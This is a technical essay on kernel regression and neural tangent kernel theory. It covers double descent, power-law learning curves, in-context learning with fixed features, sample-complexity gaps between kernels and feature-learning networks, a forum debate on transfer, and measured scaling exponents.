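In the table, the overfitting coefficient rises from about 1 to 102 as the number of examples approaches 101, the number of eigenfunctions. Without label noise this does little harm, because the unrecovered part of the target shrinks faster than the coefficient grows. When the labels have noise of variance 0.1 and the target is the strong eigenfunction, the test error is 0.13 at 10 examples, 0.20 at 51, 1.1 at 92 and about 10 at 100.

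Past 101 examples, the regression can no longer fit every noisy label. Every score is 1, and the coefficient becomes n/(n − 101). The error falls back to 0.20 at 202 examples and reaches 0.11 at 1,010. Test error that falls, rises to a peak and falls again is called double descent. It surprised people because it means more data can increase the error. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* compares the peak to a phase transition.

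According to the equations, the peak comes from a sharp drop in the eigenvalues near the n-th one. The first n eigenfunctions then receive all n units of score, and the regression has to fit the noise with them. If the eigenvalues decline gradually, there is no peak. For eigenvalues that fall as 1/i², a short calculation with the same equations gives an overfitting coefficient of about 2 at every sample size.

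A ridge also removes the peak. At 100 examples, a ridge of 0.49 raises κ from 0.0001 to 0.01 and cuts the coefficient from 102 to 1.35. The error on the strong target falls from about 10 to 0.14.

### Power-law learning curves

Eigenvalues measured on real data often decline as a power of their rank. Suppose λᵢ = i^(−a) and the target's squared coefficients are vᵢ² = i^(−b). Replacing the sum in the first equation with an integral shows that κ falls as n^(−a), which is the size of the n-th eigenvalue up to a constant. So n examples recover roughly the first n eigenfunctions, and the remaining error is the part of the target beyond them, Σ i^(−b) over i > n, which shrinks as n^(−(b−1)).

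The scaling exponent is therefore b − 1, up to a maximum of 2a, set by the small errors that remain in the eigenfunctions already recovered. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponent is ½, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. If the labels are noisy and there is no ridge, the error stops falling at the noise variance multiplied by a.

Bordelon and colleagues note that researchers have measured power-law curves of this kind on standard data sets, and that Spigler and colleagues derived the exponents for kernel regression in 2019. A straight line on a logarithmic plot is weak evidence that a particular network behaves like a kernel, because other mechanisms also produce power laws. We can test whether it does only by comparing the measured exponents with the ones kernel theory predicts.

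### Predicting the error from the training set

Using the equations requires the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which depend on the full distribution of the data. Jacot and colleagues found a way to estimate the test error without them. The equations imply that the training error is (δ/(nκ))² times the test error. The training error, δ and n are known, and they showed that κ is close to 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of the training examples' similarity matrix, with the ridge included.

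Without a ridge, the resulting estimate equals n times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the eigenvalues' reciprocals. In the two-example regression from the beginning, the weights were 6 and −2 and the eigenvalues were 1½ and ½, so the estimate is 2 × 40/(2⅔)² = 11.25.

One can also leave out each example in turn and predict it from the other. Using only the example at 1, with label 1, the prediction at 0 is ½, which misses the label 5 by 4.5. Using only the example at 0, the prediction at 1 is 2½, which misses the label 1 by 1.5. The mean of the two squared errors is again 11.25. The match is exact because this case is symmetric, and two examples are far too few for the theory, but the calculation shows why a formula that uses only training data can be informative about error on new data.

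Jacot and colleagues tested the estimate on 2,000 handwritten sevens and nines and on 1,000 examples from the Higgs particle-physics data set. It followed the true test error closely as they varied the ridge and the length scale of a Gaussian kernel. Researchers can use it to choose a kernel without a held-out set, but it requires a fit at each sample size, so it doesn't show how the structure of the data produces the error curve.

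### Predicting the curve from the raw data

Earlier tests of the equations usually computed the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions numerically from a large similarity matrix. To address that gap, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) proposed a formula for them in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. The formula applies to any kernel that depends only on the lengths of its inputs and their inner product, including the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels and the tangent kernels of fully connected networks.

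The formula uses the principal components of the data, which are the directions along which the inputs vary most, and the variance γᵢ along each. The eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials in these components. The first few, up to scale, are 1, x and x² − 1, where the −1 removes the overlap between x² and the constant. Each eigenvalue is a product of the variances of the components in the polynomial, with one factor for each power of a component, multiplied by a number that depends on the kernel and the total degree.

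For example, suppose the inputs have two components with variances 0.5 and 0.1, and the kernel is Gaussian with width 2, so each extra degree contributes a factor of ¼. Up to a common constant, the eigenvalues are 0.125 for the first component, 0.025 for the second, 0.016 for the square of the first, 0.003 for the product of the two, 0.002 for the cube of the first and 0.0006 for the square of the second. The kernel therefore learns a cubic pattern along the strong direction before a quadratic one along the weak direction.

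Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, one of them a very wide Gaussian kernel. They then applied it to images, which are not Gaussian, from CIFAR-5m (more than five million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (over 600,000 photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Each task was to separate two classes, such as vehicles and animals or even and odd digits. They predicted the test error of kernel regression at each sample size from the covariance of the pixels and a polynomial decomposition of the labels, without building the kernel's similarity matrix.

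The predicted curves closely match the measured errors for all three data sets. For polynomial targets on ImageNet images, the theory predicts how many examples a Laplacian kernel needs to bring the error down to 0.5, as well as how that number grows. Treating the images as Gaussian with equal variance in every direction gave poor predictions, so the differences in variance matter a great deal.

The match breaks down for narrow kernels. For the Laplacian and tangent kernels, it also requires inputs that vary in enough directions, around 20 by Karkada and colleagues' measure. To achieve this, they had to even out the variances somewhat and rescale every image to the same length. In their main experiments, the curves for the tangent kernel are for synthetic targets, while those for real labels use the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. The formula worked best on CIFAR-10 and got steadily worse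 on SVHN, handwritten digits and a table of mushroom characteristics, because simpler data are less Gaussian. They have no precise measure of how Gaussian the data must be for the formula to work.

Karkada and colleagues also note that their estimate of the polynomial decomposition, made from 80,000 labelled images, can at best predict the behaviour of a kernel trained on up to that many. The method explains a learning curve in terms of properties of the data, but it cannot forecast from a small labelled sample how a kernel would perform on a much larger one.

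They also trained networks in the feature-learning regime, with two hidden layers of width 8,192, on one polynomial target at a time. The kernel's eigenvalue λ still predicted which targets took longer to learn, both on Gaussian data and on CIFAR-5m, but training time grew as 1/√λ instead of 1/λ as in the kernel regime. A target with an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller therefore takes 100 times as long to learn, compared with 10,000 times as long in the kernel regime.

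### In-context learning with a fixed kernel

Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning, and many explanations of it involve specialised circuits that form during training. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) showed that a kernel method, whose features are fixed, can do a simple version of it, and that the equations above predict when it can.

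Raventós and colleagues introduced the test problem in 2023. A task is a list of d random numbers β, and the correct answer for an input x is the inner product of β and x plus a little noise. Each training example, called a context, contains L inputs with their answers and one more input whose answer the model must predict, all from the same task. With d = 5 and L = 7, a context has 47 numbers. The training contexts come from a fixed pool of only 16 tasks. The question is how well the model predicts answers for a task outside the pool.

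The memorising solution, which is optimal on the 16 training tasks, compares the context with each of them and averages their predictions, giving far more weight to the tasks that fit. The generalising solution, which is optimal on new tasks, estimates β from the context alone by ridge regression. Only the memorising solution minimises the training loss, so it is puzzling that models ever learn the generalising one.

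Turnbull and Simon worked out the kernel's eigenfunctions for this problem and found that, as the number of training contexts grows, the kernel goes through three phases:

- It first learns a polynomial of degree one, which applies the average of the 16 training tasks to the new input, whatever the context.
- It then learns a polynomial of degree three, which multiplies each input in the context by its answer, adds up the results and takes the inner product with the new input. At this point its error on new tasks is lowest.
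- Finally it learns terms of degree five, seven and higher, which pull its estimate towards the nearest task in the pool. Its error on new tasks rises to that of the memorising solution.

Its error on the training tasks falls throughout.

The sum in the second phase works because it roughly recovers the task. If β is (2, −1) and the context contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the answers are 2 and −1, and the sum of each input times its answer is 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1) = (2, −1), which is β. With random inputs the recovery is only approximate, and it improves with a longer context. The degree-three polynomial captures a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the generalising solution, which is 7/13, or 54 per cent, in this case. With 96 examples of a three-number task, the fraction is 96 per cent.

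Higher-degree terms also depend on finer statistics of the 16 tasks, starting with the mean and moving on to the covariance, the skewness, and the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so cutting the memorising solution off at degree three leaves approximately what one would get if the tasks came from the whole Gaussian distribution, which is the generalising solution. On this account, a model that generalises in context is underfitting its training objective, and it loses this ability later in training, as other researchers had seen in transformers, when it stops underfitting.

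The kernel experiments agreed with the theory up to 50,000 contexts, but the predicted curve runs to 10¹², and most of the third phase lies beyond the measurements. To reach that phase, Turnbull and Simon trained networks with a hidden layer frozen at random values, using a somewhat smaller problem and billions of contexts. These networks did best on new tasks at around a million contexts, and their error rose again from about ten million. In another run, a frozen-layer network learned to generalise from only four tasks of three numbers each. The tasks were chosen to have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. The network had not memorised them after nearly a billion contexts.

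The theory also makes a prediction about networks that do learn features. If memorisation depends on the higher statistics of the pool, removing those statistics should delay it, even with the same number of tasks. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on three pools of 256 tasks each, with identical means and covariances. The first pool consisted of ordinary random draws. The second was symmetric, and so had no skewness, and its kurtosis was cut to 30 per cent. The third was symmetric with almost no kurtosis.

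All the transformers first approached the generalising solution. Those trained on ordinary pools began to memorise first and those with reduced kurtosis later, while those without kurtosis kept generalising until training ended at 300,000 steps. The ordinary pool also had some skewness, so the cleanest comparison is between the two symmetric pools, and its result matched the prediction. The transformer is not a kernel method, because its features change, but a theory built on fixed features still correctly predicted which property of the data drives its memorisation.

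Turnbull and Simon concede that feature learning lets a model do in-context learning more efficiently. This is because, by their count, an ordinary kernel has to learn roughly L²d²/2 quadratic patterns before it learns the useful degree-three polynomial. These patterns have larger eigenvalues but contribute nothing to the answer, and there are around 600 of them for d = 5 and L = 7. To reduce the number of examples needed, they ran most of their experiments with a kernel designed for the problem, which leaves out the even-degree patterns and is linear in the final input. They expect ordinary kernels to behave the same way given enough data. They also concede that models without feature learning have great difficulty reaching the memorising phase.

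The task is also easy for a kernel, since a cubic polynomial nearly solves it. The equations failed for tasks with a single number (d = 1), where the eigenfunctions are too far from Gaussian, but worked for larger d. Turnbull and Simon believe generalisation comes from low-degree terms in other kinds of in-context learning too, but they have not shown this for nonlinear tasks or natural language.

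## What fixed features cost in training examples and transfer

In Turnbull and Simon's in-context task, an ordinary kernel has to learn roughly 600 useless quadratic patterns before it learns the cubic one that solves the task. The main theoretical argument against the kernel account is that this waste is general. A method with fixed features uses examples to learn every pattern of a given degree, whether or not the target contains it. A network that changes its features can concentrate on the few inputs that matter, and then needs far fewer examples.

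### One relevant direction among a hundred

Suppose each input is a list of 100 independent numbers of similar size, and the label is the fourth power of the first number, y = x₁⁴. More generally, the label could depend on any single weighted combination of these numbers, and the weights define a direction in 100-dimensional space.

The tangent kernel of a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights is rotation-symmetric, meaning that its value stays the same when both inputs are rotated together. It therefore learns patterns in the groups that Bordelon and colleagues described, one for each polynomial degree. For inputs of equal length with 100 coordinates, there are 100 patterns of degree one, 5,049 of degree two (the 5,050 products of two coordinates, less one because the squares add up to a constant), 171,600 of degree three, and about 4.4 million of degree four.

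Only one pattern of each degree helps to predict x₁⁴, but the kernel cannot learn it without learning the others of that degree. A quadratic pattern accounts for about 75 per cent of the variance of x₁⁴, and a degree-four pattern for the other 25 per cent. The kernel can learn the quadratic pattern from tens of thousands of examples but needs millions to learn the degree-four one.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, turned this count into a theorem for inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions. If the number of examples is smaller than d^(ℓ+1) by a factor of some small power of d, no rotation-symmetric kernel method can beat the best polynomial of degree ℓ, up to an error that vanishes as d grows. Kernel ridge regression matches that polynomial, up to the same kind of error, once it has somewhat more than d^ℓ log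 d examples. The result holds for each individual target, whereas older bounds covered only the worst target in a large class.

A kernel's prediction is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input, and n functions cannot reproduce many more than n independent patterns. The resulting lower bound on error holds for every choice of weights, even those chosen with full knowledge of the target, so a different loss or a better optimiser does not help. The target x₁³ − 3x₁, for example, has no linear or quadratic part, so a rotation-symmetric kernel does no better on it than always predicting zero until the number of examples approaches d³, which is a million for inputs of dimension d = 100.

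A network can do much better on some targets of this kind. Suppose a single neuron is trained to match the output of another neuron. Mei, Bai and Montanari showed in 2016 that, for suitable activation functions, gradient descent reaches a small error with a constant multiple of d log d examples. For d = 100, d log d is about 460. On the same target, a kernel's error stays above some positive constant even if the number of examples grows as d^k, for any fixed k.

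The height of the floor depends on the neuron. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, the linear part of the output accounts for about 73 per cent of the variance and the quadratic part for about 23 per cent. A kernel that has learned only these two parts leaves about 3 per cent unexplained, which would often be good enough in practice.

The most quoted result of this type has a similar limitation. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, studied how well weighted sums of features fixed before training can approximate a single ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs. They proved that a mean squared error below 1/50 requires either the number of features or the size of the weights to be exponential in the input dimension d. Their proof combines about 6d² ReLU neurons into a wave along one direction. Waves in randomly chosen directions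 are almost uncorrelated with any function fixed in advance, so at least one of those neurons must be hard to approximate.

One version of the theorem covers random networks of any depth. Another covers arbitrary features, including kernels, but shows only that some target neuron is hard to approximate. In both, the target neuron has a weight vector of length d³. For d = 100, its input varies on a scale of a million, so an error of 1/50 is an extremely precise fit. The theorem rules out near-perfect approximation of a neuron by fixed features, but not rough approximation. Yehudai and Shamir also proved that networks in this regime can learn polynomials of bounded degree.

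### How gradient descent finds the direction

If a network with one hidden layer starts with an output of zero and trains on squared error, the first gradient step changes each hidden neuron's weights in proportion to the neuron's output weight times the average of y·x over the examples that activate it.

If the label is y = x₁ and the inputs are Gaussian, this average points exactly along x₁ and has length ½, whatever the neuron's initial weights were. Every neuron therefore turns towards x₁ or away from it. With n examples, the average also contains random noise, whose length is about 7/√n for d = 100. The noise becomes smaller than the signal at about 200 examples.

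For y = x₁² − 1, x₁ and −x₁ have the same label, so their contributions to the gradient nearly cancel. The remaining signal is proportional to the neuron's initial weight on x₁, which is typically about 0.1 when the initial weights form a random vector of length 1 over 100 inputs. The signal is then about 0.08 and the noise about 10/√n, so one step needs about 16,000 examples, on the order of d². Each further degree typically makes the signal ten times weaker and requires a hundred times as many examples. By this rough count, one gradient step on a target with a single degree needs about as many examples as a kernel does.

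The advantage appears when the target contains parts of several degrees. Once the quadratic part of x₁⁴ has turned the neurons towards x₁, the network only has to fit a curve in one variable, and learning the degree-four part requires almost no extra examples. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved a result of this kind for Gaussian inputs and polynomials that depend on a few directions. Their method takes one gradient step on the hidden weights and then trains the output weights. It needs on the order of d² examples or more, and this power of d does not increase with the polynomial's degree. For x₁⁴ with d = 100, that is on the order of ten thousand examples, compared with the kernel's millions. The theorem requires the target's average second derivative to be non-zero along every relevant direction, so it excludes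 x₁⁴ − 6x₁² + 3, where the −6x₁² term cancels the quadratic part of x₁⁴.

The same mechanism can find several directions in turn. In the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the first term turns neurons towards x₁. A neuron with a large weight on x₁ then receives a strong signal from x₁x₂, which turns it towards x₂ as well, and the third term then turns it towards x₃ in the same way. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues named such targets staircase functions in 2021. In 2022 they proved that a version of the staircase property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for two-layer networks to learn functions of a few binary inputs by stochastic gradient descent from a number of examples proportional to d. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone lacks the property because it gives the neurons no first direction.

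Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) reduced this process to a few equations in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*. They replaced the hidden layer with an adjustable linear map followed by all products of its outputs, which gives a kernel with a trainable measure of similarity. For a target that is linear in one input, only two weights matter: the weight a that the map puts on that input, and the output weight b, which starts at zero. The loss is ½(1 − c·a·b)², where c is essentially the square root of the fixed kernel's eigenvalue for that pattern. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so learning starts slowly and then accelerates.

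For a quadratic target the product is c·a²·b, and the learning time is about 1.11/(c·a₀), where a₀ is the initial value of a. Halving a₀ doubles this time, whereas for a linear target it only adds a fixed amount. Because c scales as √λ for an eigenvalue λ, the time scales as 1/√λ, which matches measurements by Karkada and colleagues in networks outside the kernel regime. Turnbull and colleagues found that the equations roughly predicted the loss curves of real two-layer networks on low-degree targets, including the drop for each term of a staircase function. The predictions get worse when individual neurons specialise strongly, which the simplified model cannot represent.

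The estimate of d² examples for a quadratic target assumes one gradient step. A network that reuses the same examples for several steps can need far fewer. The first step shifts the output on each training example by an amount that depends on its label, so later steps effectively average the inputs with weights that are nonlinear in the labels. For the target x₁³ − 3x₁, averaging y·x gives zero, but averaging y³·x gives a vector along x₁. Dandi and colleagues proved in 2024 that a two-layer network picks up directions of this type in a fixed number of steps, with a number of examples proportional to d. A rotation-symmetric kernel needs about d³ for the same target.

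No such transformation helps with y = x₁², since the label doesn't depend on the sign of x₁. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) call directions like x₁ here hard, and analyse how networks find them when the number of examples is proportional to d. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, that the target depends on a fixed number of directions, and that only the first layer is trained. A target can have both easy and hard directions. For example, if the label is a typical function of x₁ and x₂ that doesn't change when the two are swapped, x₁ + x₂ is an easy direction and x₁ − x₂ is a hard one.

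They proved that the weights stay almost perpendicular to the hard directions for any fixed number of steps. Meanwhile, the network learns the easy directions and reaches a point where the gradient is small. Above a threshold number of examples, but not below it, the loss at that point curves downwards along a direction that overlaps with the hidden one. They proved this threshold, but they only hypothesize that training then follows the downward curve, over a time that grows as the logarithm of d. Their simulations support this hypothesis.

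A single neuron learning y = x₁² is predicted to need about 6d examples, and simulations with d between 1,000 and 4,000 agreed. That is about twelve times the d/2 needed by the best known method, which computes the direction from a specially weighted covariance matrix of the inputs. Still, at d = 1,000 the neuron needs about 6,000 examples, while a rotation-symmetric kernel has about 500,000 quadratic patterns to account for. The comparison slightly favours the neuron, because Montanari and Wang counted a run as successful when the cosine of the angle between the learned and true directions exceeded ½, which still leaves a sizeable error.

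Their account also explains a case of grokking, in which test error drops long after training error has. With d = 5,000 and 17.5 examples per dimension, the neuron first fitted chance patterns in the training set while its weights stayed unaligned with the target. The weights later turned towards the target, and the gap between training and test loss closed. The delay gets longer as the number of examples falls towards the threshold.

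A model can also learn from fewer examples than a kernel without fully leaving the neighbourhood of its initial weights. The tangent kernel comes from the first-order term in an expansion around those weights. Salesforce's *When are Neural Networks more powerful than Neural Tangent Kernels?* studies training the second-order term instead, after randomly flipping the signs of the weight changes to cancel the first-order term. For polynomials of degree p that depend on a few directions, a kernel needs about d^p examples and the second-order model about d^(p−1). With three layers and the first one fixed, the second-order model needs about d^(p/2). For p = 4 and d = 100, these are 10⁸, 10⁶ and 10⁴, ignoring constants.

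Feature learning doesn't help with every task. Learning to tell whether a string of d bits contains an odd number of ones is impractical for kernels, and researchers strongly believe that ordinary networks trained by gradient descent can't learn to do it efficiently either.

### When the inputs have a structure of their own

All these comparisons assume that the inputs vary equally in every direction, but photographs vary mostly in smooth, large-scale patterns, because neighbouring pixels are similar. Those patterns also largely determine what a photograph shows.

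Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, worked out how much this helps a kernel. In their model the target depends on d₀ of the d directions, and the inputs have r² times as much variance along those directions as along the others. The kernel then behaves as if the inputs had only

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

dimensions, and needs about d_eff^ℓ examples to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ. Suppose d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. With equal variances, d_eff is 1,024 and a quadratic target needs about a million examples. If the relevant directions have 16 times the variance, d_eff is 64 and the number falls to about 4,000. At 64 times the variance, d_eff reaches 16, so about 256 examples suffice. The kernel then does as well as if someone had removed the irrelevant directions beforehand.

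This predicts that making images vary more evenly should hurt kernels more than networks. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the fine detail of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. Two-layer networks and kernels had similar accuracy on the clean pictures, but as the noise increased, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the networks'. The same happened when they replaced the large-scale patterns with noise, on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10. So the size of the network's advantage depends on the data, and a small gap on one image benchmark doesn't rule out a very large one elsewhere.

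It also leaves open whether the advantage exists only for convenient input distributions. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues posed a version of this question in 2026. They asked whether a gradient method that must succeed on every input distribution can ever train a natural network in time much smaller than the number of fixed features needed for the same functions. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proved that it can.

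The functions in the proof take m blocks of m² bits each. Each block has a condition that some of its bits have particular values, and the function outputs yes if at least one block meets its condition. The network has one hidden layer, in which each neuron reads a single block. Training updates the hidden weights once, using only the sign of each gradient and some added noise, and then adjusts the output weights. After the first step, a small fraction of the neurons approximately count how many bits in their block match a list of bit values. For suitable neurons, this list includes every bit value that would violate the block's condition, and possibly some that would not.

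For a fixed accuracy, the training time is at most exponential in about m^(2/3), whereas the number of fixed features needed is exponential in m. The gap widens without limit as m grows, and it holds for every distribution of inputs. Three aspects of the result weaken its bearing on the dispute about real networks. It compares training time with the number of features, rather than comparing numbers of training examples. The network's wiring encodes which bits belong to which block. The fixed features must get every function in the class right on every input, while the network is allowed a small share of errors.

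### Transfer to a second task

A second practical advantage of networks is fine-tuning, in which engineers train a network on one large task and then continue training it on another with few examples. The usual explanation for why this works is that features learned on the first task, such as detectors for edges or eyes, are useful for the second.

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the kernel account rules out learning features on one task that help with another. In the infinite-width limit, training on the first task changes neither the functions that the neurons compute nor the tangent kernel. Fine-tuning is then kernel regression with the original kernel, and the first task affects only the function from which fine-tuning starts.

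John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised several objections in the comments. He asked why the neurons inside the network should stay fixed when the output changes. The author answered with the 1/√N scaling argument. Wentworth replied that this covered only a single training step, but accepted the argument after the author pointed him to the proof for many steps in Jacot's original paper.

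He then suggested that the useful features might be combinations of many neurons, which can change noticeably even when no single neuron does. The author conceded that some combinations do change, such as the one that weights each neuron by its effect on the output. But most combinations hardly change, and the kernel, which determines all further learning, does not change.

Wentworth's best point was that a fixed kernel does not rule out transfer. Many functions fit a small set of examples, and the starting function influences which one training reaches. The author agreed and weakened the claim, conceding that a kernel transfers something, but only to the extent that the new task's answers resemble the old ones.

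The two-example regression from the beginning illustrates this. Its kernel halves with each unit of distance, and its labels were 5 at the input 0 and 1 at the input 1. Suppose a second task reverses the sign of every label but supplies only one example, the label −1 at the input 1. Fine-tuning has to lower the prediction there from 1 to −1, which lowers the prediction at 0 by half as much, from 5 to 4, though the correct answer is −5. Kernel regression from scratch would predict −0.5, so starting from the first task doubles the error, from 4.5 to 9. A network with features that suit the first task could reuse them for the second by reversing its output weights.

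Wentworth also argued that kernels seemed to perform about as well as networks on the original tasks. If kernels could not transfer, then good performance and transfer in real networks would have unrelated causes, which he found less plausible than a misreading of the proofs. The post's author replied that the performance gap had been small only on easy tasks, and cited measurements in which it grew with difficulty. Wentworth then moved moderately towards the post's view. The one study he had found of transfer with tangent kernels did not help his case, because its kernel was computed from a network that had already been trained in the ordinary way.

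The discussion settles what the infinite-width theory implies, but neither side had an experiment that pretrained a kernel computed at initialisation on one realistic task and tested it on another.

### Could an infinite set of frozen features be enough?

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, rejects the premise that kernels do worse because their features are frozen. Sernau argues that an infinitely wide layer already contains every feature its neurons could compute, so the output weights can emphasise the useful ones without changing the features.

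The proof describes the layer by a density ρ, which gives how common each type of neuron is. The network's output is the average over ρ of each neuron's feature multiplied by its output weight. Training the features changes ρ by moving neurons from one type to another. Multiplying a type's output weight by some factor has the same effect on the output as multiplying its share by that factor, so the output can be changed in the same way with the features fixed. Suppose 1 per cent of the neurons respond mainly to x₁ and training would raise this to 20 per cent. Multiplying the output weights of that 1 per cent by 20 and all the others by 80/99 has the same effect. For a small movement of the neurons, Sernau derives the factor from the equation for how a fluid's density changes as it flows. The argument requires ρ to be smooth and positive for every possible type of neuron, which is true for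 Gaussian initial weights.

Sernau then argues that ordinary training finds these weights. If a small change to the features would lower the loss, so would the matching change to the output weights, and gradient descent on the output weights cannot converge while such a change exists. Sernau concludes that freezing the features does not affect the quality of the final model.

The proof shows that the frozen network can represent the same functions. The second step concerns the loss on the training set. Neither shows how many training examples the network needs to be accurate on new inputs, and a kernel can fit any training labels anyway.

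Suppose d = 100 and the useful neurons are those whose weights have a cosine of at least 0.9 with the target's direction. They make up roughly one in 10³⁷ of all randomly initialised neurons. For them to determine the output, their output weights would have to be about 10³⁷ times larger than ordinary ones, which would also raise the average squared weight by a factor of about 10³⁷. Kernel regression penalises large weights, so it fits the examples with a great many poorly aligned neurons instead. The exponential numbers in Yehudai and Shamir's theorem reflect the same trade-off between the number of features and the size of the weights.

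In the forum discussion, one commenter wondered whether a large enough random network might contain a car detector from the start. The author replied that it would, but that car detectors would be extremely rare. The author's admittedly made-up numbers were one neuron in 2⁵⁰ before training and one in 15,000 after. A frozen network with so few car detectors might be able to represent the right function but still need far too many examples to learn it.

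Sernau's kernel is the average product of two inputs' features over random neurons. For one hidden layer with Gaussian weights, this kernel is rotation-symmetric, so the theorem that Ghorbani and colleagues proved in 2019 applies at infinite width. With fewer than about d³ examples, such a network cannot beat a constant prediction on x₁³ − 3x₁, although it can represent that function to any accuracy.

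Sernau's alternative explanation is that the usual kernel corresponds to plain gradient descent, while engineers train networks with Adam, which averages recent gradients and divides each step by a running estimate of their size. Computing Adam exactly would take infinite memory at infinite width, so Sernau modified it to average the squared gradients over all the features. The resulting model is still a weighted sum of kernel values at the training inputs, with one extra factor per example. Since the 2019 theorem covers every choice of weights in such a sum, the modified optimiser cannot reduce the number of examples needed on evenly spread inputs. It can speed up training, which matters when training stops long before the model fits its data, as it did for Chizat's lazy VGG-11 at 61 per cent training accuracy.

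To test the explanation, Sernau trained six-layer transformers, the architecture behind current language models, for 40,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. Each layer of a transformer contains a small two-layer network, usually called an MLP. Sernau compared four versions of it at a range of widths:

- an ordinary MLP, trained throughout;
- the same MLP with its first layer frozen at the initial values;
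- a finite tangent kernel that imitates plain gradient descent;
- a finite tangent kernel that imitates the modified Adam.

The plain kernel ended with a higher loss than the frozen MLP. Neither learns features in that block, so something other than feature learning must explain the difference. The Adam kernel closely followed the frozen MLP at all widths, which is good evidence that the choice of optimiser accounts for part of the gap that other researchers had attributed entirely to frozen features.

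The comparison between the frozen and the trained MLP is the one that bears on feature learning. Sernau expects the two to converge as the width grows, but left the test to future work. The experiment replaced only the MLPs, and the set-up allows the rest of the transformer to keep training, including the attention layers that combine information from different words, so the model as a whole could still learn features. Every run had the same number of training steps. Testing whether frozen features need more data would require varying the amount of text and comparing the frozen and trained versions at each amount. Testing transfer would require fine-tuning both versions on a second task.

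## Measured gaps between networks and their kernels

Sernau's experiment left open whether fixed features need more data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) tested this on images in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained a network and its kernels on increasingly large training sets and measured how fast each one's test error fell.

### One network and its two kernels

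Vyas and colleagues trained a Myrtle CNN, a small network whose four convolutional layers widen from 64 to 512 channels, to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. This dataset has enough images to trace a learning curve far beyond the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They compared the network with its empirical tangent kernel at initialisation and with the infinite-width tangent kernel of the same architecture.

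Vyas and colleagues designed their comparison so that the network and both kernels would be the same model at infinite width. They used Jacot's parameterisation and squared loss, and trained all three with the same optimiser, batch size and learning rate. The learning rate was low enough for the kernels' training to converge, and they stopped each run where its test error was lowest. Any gap should therefore come from the network's finite width.

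The curve fitted to the share of misclassified test images was A(1/n + α)^β, where n is the number of training images, α allows for an error floor and β is the scaling exponent. The exponents were 0.185 for the empirical kernel, 0.213 for the infinite kernel and 0.307 for the network. When the error is well above the floor, halving it takes about 42 times as many training images for the empirical kernel, 26 times as many for the infinite kernel and 10 times as many for the network. The network's error was 15.0 per cent with 500 training images and 4.1 per cent with 64,000.

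On a second task, telling odd from even house numbers with a five-layer convolutional network, the exponents were 0.19, 0.22 and 0.28, in the same order.

Exponents are a better test than accuracy at one training-set size because learning curves can cross. Suppose that with 1,000 examples a kernel has an error of 8 per cent and a network 10 per cent, and that the kernel's exponent is 0.213 and the network's 0.307. The network overtakes the kernel at about 11,000 examples, and with a million its error is 1.2 per cent against the kernel's 1.8. Something like this happened with the dogs and horses, where the infinite kernel did better than the network on small training sets. Tuning can also lower a whole curve without changing its exponent. Kernel theory predicts exponents, so a wrong exponent is stronger evidence against it than a gap of a few points in accuracy.

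Exponents still depend somewhat on the training set-up. The table shows the network's exponent under changes to the original set-up. The infinite kernel's exponent stays at 0.213, except without early stopping, where it is 0.219.

| Change to the network's training | Exponent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.307 |
| 16 channels in the first layer instead of 64 | 0.276 |
| 1,024 channels in the first layer | 0.279 |
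| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |
| All examples in every step | 0.294 |
| No momentum | 0.310 |
| No early stopping | 0.292 |

### Very wide networks and very small steps

If networks do better than their infinite kernels but converge to them as width grows, then widening a network must eventually make it worse. Vyas and colleagues looked for this effect with 4,000 images of dogs and horses. Widening steadily lowered the empirical kernel's error towards that of the infinite kernel. The network's error fell at first, then rose towards the infinite kernel's error from below. With only 1,000 images of house numbers, they could widen the network to 4,096 channels, and the rise was clearer. It also appeared in an artificial task with 30 noisy inputs, where the label was the product of the first two.

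The usual advice to make networks wider therefore holds only up to a point, at least in this parameterisation. The kernel equivalence applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but nearly all networks used in practice are much narrower than that.

The learning rate matters as much. At a rate 1,000 times lower, the network's exponent fell to 0.204, slightly below the infinite kernel's. The kernel account doesn't predict this sensitivity, because at infinite width the learning rate makes no difference as long as training converges. *Is deeper better?* (2020) had found a similar pattern at a fixed training set size. Networks approached the test error of their kernels at small learning rates, and the gap grew at larger ones. A network of depth seven did better than one of depth one at small learning rates, but worse when both used their best rates.

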